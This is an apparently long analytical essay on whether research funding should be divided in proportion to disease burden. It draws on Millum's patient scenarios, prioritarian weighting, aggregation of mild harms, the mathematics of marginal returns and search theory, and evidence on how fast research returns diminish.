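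Funders can divide research money, so they don't need lotteries. They still have to decide whether a mild disease should get anything when the money could go to a grave one. Hooker accepts proportional division in some cases. If Joe has agreed to pay Jack £400 and Jill £800 but has only £600, he should pay them £200 and £400. One reason is that lenders benefit from knowing they will recover the same proportion of their loans if a borrower runs short. Patients have no such agreement with a research funder, so this defence of proportional shares doesn't extend to them.

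Hooker also doubts that need is what matters. The neediest people are usually the worst off, and they usually gain the most from help, so the three are easy to confuse. To separate them, he imagines two people who would benefit equally from something, one who needs it more and one who is worse off overall. He thinks helping the worse-off person is more important, and that need matters mainly as a sign of who is worse off. Prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, and Millum uses a moderate form of it to test the proportional rule.

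### Millum's hundred patients

Millum imagines a population of 100 patients, each with disease A or disease B, and a single funder with $12 million for research. Each $1 million spent on a disease removes one DALY from every patient who has it. No patient reaches full health however the funder divides the money, so no money is wasted.

He compares the proportional rule with two other ways of dividing the money. The "most benefit" rule removes as many DALYs as possible, and the "equal outcomes" rule does as much as possible for the patients who are worst off. The table shows the DALYs that remain under each rule. Brackets show the split between A and B in millions of dollars.

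| Scenario | Patients | DALYs lost per patient | Proportional | Most benefit | Equal outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 A, 50 B | 40 A, 20 B | 2,400 (8 and 4) | 2,400 (any split) | 2,400 (12 and 0) |
| 2 | 75 A, 25 B | 30 A, 30 B | 2,250 (9 and 3) | 2,100 (12 and 0) | 2,400 (6 and 6) |
| 3 | 75 A, 25 B | 40 A, 20 B | 2,685 (10.3 and 1.7) | 2,600 (12 and 0) | 2,600 (12 and 0) |
| 4 | 25 A, 75 B | 40 A, 20 B | 1,840 (4.8 and 7.2) | 1,600 (0 and 12) | 2,200 (12 and 0) |

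(For the most benefit in scenario 2, Millum prints 2,050, but his figures for the two diseases, 1,350 and 750, add up to 2,100.)

In this model, the total good depends only on how many people have each disease. A million dollars removes 75 DALYs if spent on a disease with 75 patients and 25 DALYs if spent on one with 25 patients, however ill the patients are.

In scenarios 2 and 4, doing the most good conflicts with helping the worst off, and the proportional rule is a compromise between them. All the patients in scenario 2 start equally ill. Spending everything on the common disease leaves patients with A at 18 DALYs each and patients with B at 30. Equal spending leaves everyone at 24 but removes fewer DALYs in total. The proportional rule leaves them at 21 and 27, and the total it removes is also in between. In scenario 4 the rarer disease is the worse one, and the proportional rule again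 gives an intermediate result. Whether this is the right balance depends on how much priority the worse off should have.

The proportional rule does worse in the other two scenarios. In scenario 1, every split removes the same number of DALYs, so the funder could help the sicker patients without reducing the overall benefit. Putting all the money into A would bring each of its patients down to 28 DALYs, but the proportional rule leaves them at 32. In scenario 3, disease A is both more common and worse for each patient, so putting everything into A serves both aims. The proportional rule gives $1.7 million to B, which leaves 2,685 DALYs instead of 2,600 and leaves the worse-off patients more ill than necessary.

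The results depend on what counts as equal scientific opportunity. In Millum's model, a million dollars removes a fortieth of the burden of a disease that causes 40 DALYs per patient, but a twentieth of the burden of one that causes 20, so the milder disease is easier to reduce in percentage terms. His criticism would have been stronger on this point if he had assumed that a million dollars removes a fortieth of either disease's burden. The proportional rule would then be worse on both counts in scenario 1 as well, removing 500 DALYs, while spending everything on A would remove 600.

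The model also assumes that every patient gets the benefits of research, but many people in poorer countries live far from hospitals that could provide new drugs or can't afford them. Millum argues that this doesn't justify favouring research on the diseases of rich countries, even though more patients there would get the results. People with poor access to care are usually worse off, which he thinks gives them priority. He adds that funders can choose research that will reach more people, such as work on a drug that doesn't need refrigeration.

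### How much extra weight?

Millum concludes that the plain rule gives too little to diseases that are especially bad for each patient. Under his severity-weighted proportional rule, a patient whose disease is twice as bad as another's has a claim to *more* than twice the research resources. He compares lung cancer with low back pain, which cause similar total DALYs in some rich countries. Far more people have back pain, but lung cancer is much worse for each patient. The plain rule would give the two diseases similar budgets, while the severity-weighted rule would give more to lung cancer.

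The amended rule has nearly the same form as Wintein and Heilmann's formula. The harm to each patient is the amount of the claim, and the extra weight is its strength. But Millum doesn't say how large the weight should be. In scenario 4, the plain rule gives $4.8 million to the severe disease. If each DALY suffered by a patient with that disease counts one and a half times as much, the disease's budget rises to $6 million, and if each counts three times as much, it rises to $8 million.

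In her 2025 draft, Wang objects that a rule with such an ill-defined weight can't directly guide action. In the 2026 published version, she makes the milder point that every prioritarian view has to say who is worst off and how much extra weight they should get. Her objection holds for exact budgets, which nobody can calculate without choosing a number. But even an unspecified weight rules out some budgets. In Millum's example, any weight above one would give lung cancer more than back pain, provided research on both is equally promising. The plain rule sets the weight at exactly one, and its supporters need to defend that choice too.

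When deciding which treatments to fund, health services in Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom accept a higher cost for the same health gain if the condition is more severe, according to *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare*. *Adaptation and illness severity* reports that Norway measures severity by how many good years of life a patient loses compared with a reference life. Officials can therefore choose a definition and apply it, though that doesn't make their choice correct. These countries apply the extra weight to the benefits of a particular treatment, not to a disease's share of the budget. A research funder who copied them would compare what projects achieve for their cost, counting gains to sicker patients for more. That is closer to equal marginal returns than to either version of the proportional rule.

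Deciding who is worst off can be as difficult as choosing the weight. Most people who catch malaria recover, but some die, many of them young children. Malaria may not seem exceptionally severe to a funder who looks at the average patient, but it is among the worst diseases if the funder looks at the people who die. Millum avoids this problem in his scenarios by assuming that every patient with a given disease has the same burden.

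### Many mild harms and a few grave ones

Both versions of the rule add up harms across people, so a mild condition can get a large budget if enough people have it. Wang notes that back and neck pain caused 3.37 per cent of global DALYs in 2019, while malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8 per cent. If research on them were equally promising, the plain rule would give back and neck pain about $89 for every $100 that went to malaria and tuberculosis. Wang called this counterintuitive in her draft. She now says intuitions may diverge, but cites surveys in which people gave priority to severely ill patients even when this produced less health overall. The surveys were about treatment, but she thinks it reasonable to suppose that people feel the same way about research.

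Hooker's example of the finger shows why adding up small harms troubles people. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a little finger, simple addition implies that saving 1,001 fingers is better than saving one life. Yet each of the 1,001 people would lose far less than the person who would die, and could agree that this person has the stronger claim. It isn't obvious why their claims should outweigh that person's when combined if none of them does so alone. *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* concludes that no rule for maximising a total can be the only standard for rationing health care. It considers allocation by need as an alternative, under which a patient with a lethal but curable disease has a greater need than one with a troublesome skin condition.

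The main argument for adding up small harms relies on a series of comparisons. Most people would agree that it is better to save a thousand people from losing 39 years of healthy life than to save one person from losing 40. It also seems better to save a million people from losing 38 years than a thousand from losing 39. If every such step is correct, and the steps can be chained together, then saving enough people from a very mild harm is better than saving one person from a grave one. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which step is wrong or deny that the steps can be chained together.

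Another argument appeals to risk. People accept a small risk of dying on the road to see a film across town, and nobody thinks this irrational. Research mostly helps people who aren't ill yet, so one could treat malaria and back pain as similar risks and fund research on each according to its expected harm. But the driver accepts a risk for her own benefit, whereas the people at risk of dying from malaria are mostly not the people who would gain from research on back pain in rich countries. The comparison therefore gives only limited support to accepting deaths in one group in order to relieve pain in another.

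A compromise is to count smaller harms only when they are serious enough to compare with the graver one. Back pain that keeps someone from working for years might count when weighed against tuberculosis, while occasional stiffness would not, however many people had it. Funders could do this by treating people with disabling back pain as a separate group. Millum allows such divisions where funders can identify the patients in advance, and gives drug-resistant tuberculosis as an example. But wherever funders draw the line, two patients on either side of it may be almost equally ill, and only one of them would count.

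Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't settle this dispute. If a year of healthy life counted ten times as much for the dying person in Hooker's example, it would take more than 10,000 fingers to outweigh the life instead of more than 1,000. The severity-weighted rule is an improvement for people who think the plain rule gives too much to mild conditions, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks *no* number of mild harms can outweigh a death.

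### Which of Millum's verdicts need constant returns?

Millum's model assumes that the twelfth million dollars spent on a disease does as much good as the first, so spending everything on one disease does the most total good in scenarios 2, 3 and 4. Millum recognises that real funders shouldn't do that, because research on one disease can help with another and science is unpredictable enough that hedging makes sense. These reasons support spreading money across diseases, but not necessarily in proportion to severity, with or without extra weight.

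Suppose instead that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the money spent on any disease gives each patient the same number of healthy years. The good done by the next dollar is then proportional to the number of patients divided by the money already spent, and the funder does the most good by dividing the budget in proportion to each disease's number of patients.

| Scenario | Most benefit with constant returns | Most benefit with logarithmic returns | Proportional rule |
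|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any split | 6 and 6 | 8 and 4 |
| 2 | 12 and 0 | 9 and 3 | 9 and 3 |
| 3 | 12 and 0 | 9 and 3 | 10.3 and 1.7 |
| 4 | 0 and 12 | 3 and 9 | 4.8 and 7.2 |

On this curve, the criticisms from scenarios 1 and 3 no longer hold. In both, the proportional rule gives the worse disease more than it would get if the funder only wanted to do the most good. The rule gives up some total benefit to help sicker patients, as a moderate prioritarian would want, and it may already give them enough. In scenario 4, the rule is still a compromise. In scenario 2, it now does the most good possible but still leaves equally ill patients with unequal health.

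Millum argues that his lessons would survive without constant returns, as long as scientific opportunity doesn't vary systematically with a disease's prevalence, severity or past funding. He thinks this condition holds, because past research may have used up the easy discoveries or laid the groundwork for better ones. But a funder dividing this year's budget also needs to know whether the tenth million spent on a disease will achieve less than the first. If it will, the plain rule may give the worse off all the priority they should have, even if past funding shows no consistent effect on opportunity.

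His amended rule has a better defence if each doubling of money removes the same *fraction* of each disease's burden, instead of the same number of DALYs per patient. The plain proportional rule then does the most good, but it gives the worse off no extra priority. If a funder counts each healthy year as worth twice as much when it goes to patients with the worse disease, that disease's weight in the formula doubles, which gives exactly the severity-weighted proportional rule.

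## When does a proportional split do the most good?

Proportional shares do the most good if every doubling of effort removes the same fraction of each problem. A planner can use simple calculus to work out which other assumptions lead to the proportional rule, and how much good is lost by following it when those assumptions are false.

### The condition for the best split

Suppose a planner has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several problems. Let S be a problem's severity, x the total effort spent on it, and f(x) the share of the problem that this effort solves. If a problem causes 200 lost years and x units of effort solve a fifth of it, then S·f(x) is 40 years. The planner wants to maximize the sum of S·f(x) over all the problems.

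The marginal return on a problem is S·f′(x), where f′(x) is the slope of f, or how much more of the problem one further unit would solve. As long as these returns differ, the planner can gain by moving a little effort to the problem with the higher one, so at the best split:

S·f′(x) = μ, for every problem that receives effort

Here μ is the same for all of them. A problem that receives nothing must have a marginal return of μ or less on its first unit, because otherwise the planner should have given it something. This is the equal-marginal-returns rule, which led to the 8 and 3 split in the example of problems A and B.

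The rule predates its uses in health or charity. Patriksson (2006), in *A survey on the continuous nonlinear resource allocation problem*, traces it to Hermann Heinrich Gossen, a Prussian civil servant who asked in 1854 how people should divide their limited time among several pleasures. Gossen argued that they should enjoy each one in part and stop when all are equally intense. Economists took little notice of his work until the 1870s. Mathematicians call the version that covers unfunded problems Gibbs' Lemma, after the scientist J. Willard Gibbs, who used similar reasoning about chemical mixtures in equilibrium.

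Equalizing marginal returns gives the best split only if returns diminish on every problem. If returns rise at first, a small budget should go to a single project, as Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008) show in *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*.

Severity matters in this condition only when multiplied by f′(x), which is why some health economists object to setting priorities by the burden of disease. *Burden of disease and priority setting* (Mooney and Wiseman, 2000) argues that the practice is likely to make health care less efficient and less fair. *Burden of Illness Estimates for Priority Setting* recommends that analysts spend their time estimating the costs and benefits of marginal changes instead. It allows an exception for research on a disease about which funders know nothing except its size, but describes such ignorance as very rare. Even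 then, a funder has to assume something about the curve f to turn sizes into budgets.

### Logarithmic returns

Suppose that f(x) = k·ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of x then adds the same amount to f. The slope of this curve is k/x, so the condition for the best split becomes:

S·k/x = μ, and therefore x = S·k/μ

Effort should be proportional to S·k, so splitting it in proportion to severity is exactly right when k is the same for every problem. If problem A is ten times as bad as problem B and gets 10 units of effort to B's 1, the next unit would solve a tenth as large a fraction of A as of B. Because A is ten times as bad, that unit would do the same amount of good on either problem.

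The constant k measures tractability, because on this curve 1 per cent more effort solves about k per cent of the problem, however much effort has already gone into it. If A were half as tractable as B, the best split of the 11 units would be 5 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, or about 9.2 units for A and 1.8 for B.

A related result holds for every curve with diminishing returns. Multiplying both sides of the general condition by x and rearranging gives:

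x = S·[x·f′(x)]/μ

The term in brackets is the problem's tractability at its current level of effort. At the best split, effort is always proportional to severity times tractability. Toby Ord's principle that equally tractable risks should get resources in proportion to their size follows from this only if the risks are equally tractable *at the proportional split*. On most curves tractability changes as effort grows, so two problems that are equally tractable today may not be once the planner has moved money between them. A funder who already divides effort proportionally can test for this. If 1 per cent more effort would solve the same share of every problem, and returns diminish, no other split does more good.

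The formula k·ln x can't be right at the extremes. It goes to minus infinity as effort, x, approaches zero, and for large enough x it implies that more than the whole problem has been solved. Cotton-Barratt, whose conjecture Ord adopted, expects logarithmic returns only in the middle range of a field, where problems of each order of difficulty are about equally common.

One way to repair the lower end is to use f(x) = k·ln(1 + x/c), which is zero when effort is zero. The constant c is the effort at which the marginal return falls to half its starting value. If c is 0.1 units, the best split of 11 units is about 10.1 and 0.9, which is nearly proportional. If c is 1 unit, the best split is about 10.8 and 0.2, and with a budget of less than 9 units B should get nothing. So even when returns are roughly logarithmic, the proportional rule works well only if the smaller problem's share is much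 larger than c.

### Flatter and steeper curves

Returns may fall faster or more slowly than on a logarithmic curve. A convenient family of curves has the slope f′(x) = x^(−η), where the curvature η measures how fast marginal returns fall as effort grows. The condition for the best split is then S·x^(−η) = μ, which gives:

x proportional to S^(1/η)

When η is 1, this is the proportional rule. The table shows what other values of η imply for A and B, which have severities of 10 and 1.

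| η | Marginal return after effort doubles | Best ratio of A to B | Units for A | Units for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of what it was | everything to A | 11 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 77% | 464 to 1 | 10.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 100 to 1 | 10.89 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 to 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 3.2 to 1 | 8.4 | 2.6 |

The best ratio is very sensitive to η. At equal effort, the marginal return on A is ten times that on B, so the planner has to add effort to A until its marginal return falls by a factor of ten. On a logarithmic curve (η = 1), A then gets ten times as much effort as B. When η is 0.5, it gets a hundred times as much. Anyone who defends proportional shares because they do the most good is therefore making an empirical claim that η is close to 1.

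In the invented example of A and B, the marginal return on A fell from 600 years for the first unit to 6 for the tenth. A hundredfold fall over a tenfold increase in effort means an η of about 2, which is why the best whole-number split was 8 and 3.

When η is 2, the remaining harm is inversely proportional to effort, so doubling the effort on a problem halves its remaining harm. The best split then makes effort proportional to the square root of severity. William Press reached a similar rule for airport security. He imagined that exactly one traveller is a terrorist and that the authorities know each traveller's probability of being that person, but can pull only some travellers aside for extra screening. Press concluded that the authorities should screen people in proportion to the square root of their probability, because this minimises the average number of checkpoints the terrorist reaches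 before a screening catches him. Someone a hundred times as likely to be the terrorist would be ten times as likely to be screened.

Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, replied that Press chose the wrong aim. A terrorist with a bomb needs to get past a checkpoint only once, so the authorities should minimise his chance of getting past the first one. That chance falls linearly as screening increases, so η is 0 and the authorities should screen the people most likely to be the terrorist. Meng's example has 880 travellers and enough staff to screen 220. Forty travellers each have a 1 in 100 chance of being the terrorist, 200 have a 1 in 400 chance, and 640 have a 1 in 6,400 chance.

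| Who gets the 220 screenings | Chance that the terrorist escapes one checkpoint | Average number of checkpoints before a screening |
|---|---|---|
| The 220 likeliest travellers | 15% | infinite |
| In proportion to probability | 22% | 3.2 |
| In proportion to its square root | 34% | 2.2 |
| Everyone equally | 75% | 4 |

(Nobody can have more than a 100 per cent chance of a search, so the proportional rule screens the first 40 travellers for certain and divides the other 180 screenings in proportion.)

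The travellers and their probabilities are the same in both columns, but the best rule differs. The proportional rule comes second for both aims. To find the best split, a planner needs to know what the effort is for as well as how severe each problem is.

### Returns in a search

For any given η, the best ratio of A to B doesn't depend on the size of the budget, though on some other curves it does. During and after the Second World War, Bernard Koopman worked out for the US Navy how to divide a search between two regions when an enemy vessel might be in either one. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) sets out the derivation.

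Koopman assumed that a searcher's path is partly random, because navigational errors make even a systematic search cross some of the same water twice. If the searcher sweeps an area equal to x times the size of the region, the probability of finding a vessel that is there is 1 − e^(−x), which approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it. Sweeping an area equal to the whole region finds the vessel 63 per cent of the time, sweeping twice that area 86 per cent, and sweeping three times that area 95 per cent.

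Many problems could have returns like this, with each unit of effort solving the same fraction of whatever remains. If f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) for both A and B, the condition for the best split is:

10·e^(−x) on A = e^(−x) on B, so that (effort on A) − (effort on B) = ln 10, or about 2.3 units

The best split gives A about 2.3 units more than B whenever the budget is above 2.3 units. Below that, B gets nothing. With 5 units, A gets 3.65 and B gets 1.35. With 11 units they get 6.65 and 4.35, and with 100 units they get about 51 and 49. The proportional split of 10 to 1 is best only when the budget is about 2.8 units. A should get more than its proportional share of a smaller budget and less than that share of a larger one. A planner with a large budget can nearly solve A and then has little reason to spend more on it, even though it was once ten times as bad as B.

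Tractability also works differently on this curve. Koopman's two regions can differ in size, and a larger region takes more effort to cover. If a vessel has a 20 per cent chance of being in one region and an 80 per cent chance of being in another eight times as large, the search should begin in the smaller region, because the probability per square mile is twice as high there. Likewise, the first unit of effort should go to the problem with the highest severity relative to the effort needed to solve it.

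An easier problem shouldn't always get more effort, however. If two problems are equally severe but one is twice as easy, so that a unit of effort on it counts as two, the first 0.35 units should all go to the easier problem. But once the total budget passes 1.4 units, the harder problem should get more than half of it. The best split of 11 units is 3.9 for the easier problem and 7.1 for the harder one. On a logarithmic curve, by contrast, a higher k always means a larger share.

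Koopman also found that a searcher loses nothing by deciding in stages. If the first search fails and more ships become available, sending them where they add the most to the chance of success gives each area the same total effort as planning the whole search in advance. A funder with diminishing returns can likewise spend each year's budget where the marginal return is highest, provided earlier years haven't already put too much into one problem.

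### What does the wrong split cost?

A planner who uses the wrong ratio may still do nearly as much good as possible. When η is 0.5, the curve is f(x) = 2√x and the best ratio is 100 to 1. The sums of S·f(x) for 11 units are:

| Split | Units for A and B | Total good |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 10.89 and 0.11 | 66.7 |
| Everything to the worst problem | 11 and 0 | 66.3 |
| Proportional | 10 and 1 | 65.2 |
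| Equal | 5.5 and 5.5 | 51.6 |

(On this scale 2√x is too large to be a share of a problem, but multiplying it by the same small number for A and B would change neither the best split nor the percentages.)

The proportional split gives B about nine times as much effort as the best split does, but it does only 2 per cent less good. Compared with the best split, it moves 0.89 units of effort from A to B, which loses 2.8 units of good at A and gains 1.3 at B. The net loss is small because most of the budget stays on A, where it does the most good. Equal shares do 23 per cent less good than the best split.

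The next table shows how much of the budget a planner could save by switching to the best split while doing at least as much good, for A and B with 11 units. These savings are easier to compare across curves than percentages of total good, since some curves have no natural zero.

| Returns | Waste under proportional split | Waste with everything on A | Waste under equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (η = 0) | 8% | 0 | 45% |
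| η = 0.375 | 6% | 0.1% | 42% |
| η = 0.5 | 4% | 1% | 40% |
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 0 | 100% | 32% |
| η = 2 | 21% | 100% | 21% |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 48% | 66% | 10% |

The entries of 100 per cent arise because these formulas count a problem that gets no effort as infinitely bad. On more realistic curves the waste would be lower. Still, the table suggests a reason to use the proportional rule when a planner doesn't know the shape of the curve. For values of η from 0 to 2, the proportional split never wastes more than 21 per cent of the budget in this example, while an equal split can waste 45 per cent and putting everything on A can waste even more.

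At an η of 2, the proportional and equal splits do the same amount of good. Suppose two problems have severities of 10 and 1, and a problem of severity S that gets x units of effort has S/x harm remaining. With 11 units of effort, the proportional split leaves 10/10 + 1/1 = 2, the equal split leaves 10/5.5 + 1/5.5 = 2, and the best split leaves about 1.6. The proportional and equal splits tie for any number of problems and any severities. Press noticed this in his work on profiling, where choosing people strictly in proportion to their risk caught the terrorist no sooner, on average, than choosing them at random.

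The last row of the table may make the proportional rule look worse than it is. With 11 units to spend, the best split removes 10.97 of the 11 units of harm and the proportional split removes 10.63, a difference of 3 per cent. But the proportional split leaves 14 times as much harm, nearly all of it from B. By the time A is almost solved, the planner has spent several units on it that could have nearly solved B too. How large a mistake this is depends on how much the money could achieve elsewhere.

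The example also makes the rule look safer than it is because it has only two problems. Suppose A has a severity of 10 and a hundred other problems each have a severity of 1. The proportional rule gives A only 9 per cent of the budget. If η is 0.5, A should get half, and the proportional rule wastes 21 per cent of the budget, compared with 4 per cent in the two-problem example. If returns are constant, it wastes 82 per cent, because nearly all the money goes to problems on which it does a tenth as much good. A funder with a long list of minor problems therefore has more reason to find out how fast returns fall than a funder choosing between two large ones.

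### Does effort remove a share of the harm?

Every result so far assumes that a given amount of effort removes the same *share* of each problem, so that the good done is S·f(x). This is reasonable when effort gives a chance of solving the whole problem. If a research programme has a 5 per cent chance of finding a cure, it removes 5 per cent of the expected harm, and the cure does more good when the disease is more severe.

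Other work gives each person about the same benefit however ill they are, as in Millum's example of a hundred patients. With n sufferers and a benefit of g(x) to each, the good done is n·g(x), and the best split satisfies n·g′(x) = μ. This condition doesn't depend on severity per person, so effort should be proportional to n^(1/η), which is n when returns are logarithmic.

The best split can depend on why A is ten times as severe as B. If A affects ten times as many people and harms each of them as much as B does, then with logarithmic returns the best split is 10 and 1, whether effort removes a share of the harm or gives each person a fixed benefit. If A affects the same number of people but harms each of them ten times as much, the best split is still 10 and 1 when effort removes a share of the harm, but 5.5 and 5.5 when it gives each person a fixed benefit. Total DALYs are the same in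 both cases, so a funder who relies on them is implicitly assuming that treatments help the sickest patients most, which is more plausible for cures than for drugs that relieve symptoms.

A further assumption is that the benefits of solving different problems add up. *When causes multiply*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers cases in which they multiply instead. A vaccination campaign needs both vaccines and people to give them, and doubling the supply of one achieves little if there is almost none of the other. Suppose 1 per cent more effort on vaccines raises the campaign's total effect by 0.6 per cent, and 1 per cent more on staff raises it by 0.2 per cent. If these percentages hold however much effort each part receives, the best split is 3 to 1 in favour of vaccines. The rule has the same form as with logarithmic returns, but each part's share is now proportional to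 its tractability alone, and neither part has a separate severity.

### What counts as one problem?

The best splits in these examples seem to depend on whether people count something as one problem or several. If η is 0.5 and a planner divides 11 units in proportion to severity squared, A gets 10.89 units as a single problem, a total of 10.78 as two problems with a severity of 5 each, and 10 as ten problems with a severity of 1 each. When η is 2, dividing A into smaller problems raises its total instead, from 8.4 units as one problem to 9.0 as two and 10 as ten.

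Among rules that make effort proportional to some power of severity, S^a, only the proportional rule gives a problem the same total effort whether it is counted as one problem or as two halves. The two halves together get effort proportional to 2·(S/2)^a = 2^(1−a)·S^a, which equals S^a only if a is 1.

A more general result comes from bankruptcy theory, which studies how to divide an estate that is too small to pay everyone's claims. Barry O'Neill proved in 1982 that, given a few other conditions, the proportional rule is the only one under which creditors can never change their total payment by merging or splitting claims. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) lists these conditions, which include treating equal claims equally, paying out the whole estate and ignoring people with no claim.

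Some well-known alternatives fail this test. Under "constrained equal awards", everyone gets the same amount, up to the size of their claim. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) notes that a creditor can then profit by splitting a claim of 2 into two claims of 1. If two people claim 2 each from an estate of 2, each gets 1. If one of them splits their claim, each of the three claims gets two-thirds, so that person receives four-thirds. A charity could do something similar under an equal split by presenting one disease as several.

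The proportional rule gives less protection against people who exaggerate. Zumer and colleagues study creditors who must pay to prove their claims and can also pay to support false ones. They find that under the proportional rule, creditors reliably report the truth only if honest proof is free and each extra dollar of false claims costs at least a dollar. Patient groups would have a similar reason to favour high estimates of their disease's burden if their budgets rose with those estimates.

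Proportional shares don't change when problems are relabelled, which helps prevent disputes but doesn't show that these shares do the most good. Relabelling doesn't change what effort can achieve, so it can't change the best split either. The shares changed in the example because the planner applied the same curve to A as a whole and then to each of its parts, and the curve generally can't be correct for both.

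Suppose A consists of ten separate problems, each as severe as B and each with the curve 2√x. Progress on one doesn't help with the others, so a planner has to spread A's effort across all ten. The same effort then solves less than a third as much of A as it would if every discovery applied to the whole problem. A and B therefore aren't equally solvable in the sense that the 100 to 1 ratio requires, and the best split is 10 to 1. If every discovery does help with all of A, then A is a single problem and 100 to 1 is right.

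The proportional rule has a much broader defence when problems consist of separate parts. If solving a given share of a problem takes effort in proportion to its size, the good done is S·f(x/S), and its slope is f′(x/S). The slopes are equal when x/S is equal, so proportional shares are best for every curve with diminishing returns, and η no longer matters. Opinion polls are an example. In 1934, Jerzy Neyman showed how to divide a fixed number of interviews among groups to get the most accurate overall estimate. If opinions vary equally within each group, a group with ten times the population should get ten times the interviews.

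In much practical work, the cost of solving a given share of a problem also grows in proportion to the problem's size. Reaching half the people in ten similar villages costs about ten times as much as reaching half the people in one. Research usually isn't like this, because a new drug costs no more to discover when a million people need it than when a thousand do. The proportional rule is therefore better justified for delivering help to similar groups of people than for research, where philosophers have mostly defended it.

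Many real problems fall between the two cases. Cancer is a collection of diseases with different causes and treatments, but a method developed for one sometimes works for others. If η were 0.5, treating cancer as one problem would lead to a very different budget than treating it as a hundred, but with logarithmic returns the budget would be the same. Spreading effort over ten separate parts changes k·ln x into k·ln(x/10), which is lower by a constant but has the same slope, so the planner can find the best split without deciding how many problems there are.

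## How fast do returns diminish in practice?

For research, the claim that proportional shares do the most good depends largely on returns being roughly logarithmic, with a curvature η close to 1. There is a theoretical argument that whole fields of research should have such returns, and there are data to compare it with, though most of them measure something slightly different from η.

### Why a field might have logarithmic returns

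A field such as cancer research contains many problems, some of which might take a month to solve and others a century. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns in such a field tend to be logarithmic over a wide range of effort. He calls this the law of logarithmic returns, and thinks it could also apply to lobbying for a set of related policies or to a series of improvements in an industry.

The argument assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that about as many problems take between 10 and 100 units of effort as take between 100 and 1,000. It also assumes that hard problems are, on average, worth about as much as easy ones, and that no single problem is worth far more than all the others. Suppose there are 20 problems in each of those two ranges, and researchers solve the easiest first. Solving the second 20 takes about ten times as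 much effort as solving the first 20 but does the same amount of good. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore yields about as much benefit as the last, and the same is true of each doubling.

Researchers rarely know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt considers two other cases. If they knew the difficulty and benefit of every problem, they would start with the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. These ratios also range over several orders of magnitude, so returns are again roughly logarithmic, though perhaps over a different range of effort. If they knew neither, they might divide their effort equally among all unsolved problems. They would still solve the easiest problem first, because it needs the least work, but by then they would have put the same effort into every other problem. Cotton-Barratt expects real fields to fall somewhere between these two cases.

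Cotton-Barratt tests this with 100 problems of equal benefit. The first takes 1 unit of effort, and each one after that takes 1.05 times as much as the one before, so the hardest takes 125. Because the benefits are equal, the easiest problem always has the best ratio of benefit to effort, which leaves only two orders to compare. In the table, the numbers of problems solved in parallel are his, and the other figures follow from his assumptions.

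| Total effort | Solved, easiest first | Effort to solve the next one | Solved, all in parallel | Effort to solve the next one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 58 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 98 | 81 | 47 |

With logarithmic returns, doubling the total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 should double the effort needed for the next solution. When researchers take the easiest problems first, the effort needed almost exactly doubles. When they work on everything in parallel, it rises only 1.4 times, which corresponds to an η of about 0.5. Returns fall more slowly in parallel partly because each solved problem leaves fewer to share the effort, and partly because researchers still have easier problems left. This doesn't make parallel work better, since researchers who work this way have solved fewer problems at every stage.

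With 200 problems instead of 100, each still 1.05 times as hard as the last, the same doubling of effort cuts the marginal return by a factor of 1.9, so η is about 0.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the slower decline matters much in practice, because work in a field usually raises new questions instead of using up a fixed list. He suggests one possible exception, the classification of finite simple groups, which was a long mathematical project with a definite end. Returns can also fall faster than logarithmically if the easiest discoveries tend to be the most valuable, which he accepts is sometimes true.

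Even if the law held in every field, fields could still differ in tractability. Suppose the problems in field A range over four orders of magnitude in difficulty and those in field B over two. Each tenfold increase in effort then solves a quarter of A's problems but half of B's, so A should get less than its proportional share.

### The historical record

In a companion essay, *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) offered evidence from drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. Such data fit the law if people have to increase their effort by a steady percentage each year to make the same annual gain.

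Drug research is a well-documented case. Jack Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. On a logarithmic curve, the return on the next dollar is inversely proportional to cumulative spending, so we would expect a hundredfold fall if cumulative spending had also grown a hundredfold. If cumulative spending had grown by more than that, η would be below 1.

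The decline in drugs per billion dollars stopped around 2010. Jack Scannell describes the number as roughly flat since then in Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*. If returns were logarithmic, the number would have continued to fall, because companies went on spending. But the newer drugs tend to have fewer eligible patients, partly because companies have turned towards rare diseases, so the health gained per dollar may have kept falling.

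In a standard experience curve, each doubling of the total number of a product ever made cuts its unit cost by a fixed percentage, say 20 per cent. These returns are logarithmic when measured in percentages, but they diminish faster when measured in money. The first doubling saves 20 per cent of the original cost, the second saves 16 per cent and the third about 13 per cent, which corresponds to an η of about 1.3.

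The choice of unit matters even more for computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. According to an OECD review, they calculated that number by dividing research spending by a scientist's wage, rather than by counting people. Productivity on this measure fell by about 6.8 per cent a year for chips and 5 per cent for seed yields. The density of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the end of the period this took eighteen times as many researchers as in 1971, according to the blog Slate Star Codex.

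Returns to chip research have been close to logarithmic if every doubling of density is worth the same, because density doubled at a steady pace while the number of researchers grew by a steady percentage. But if the benefit is proportional to density itself, returns have been strongly increasing, since density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. Any estimate of η from such data therefore depends on how much a denser chip is assumed to be worth.

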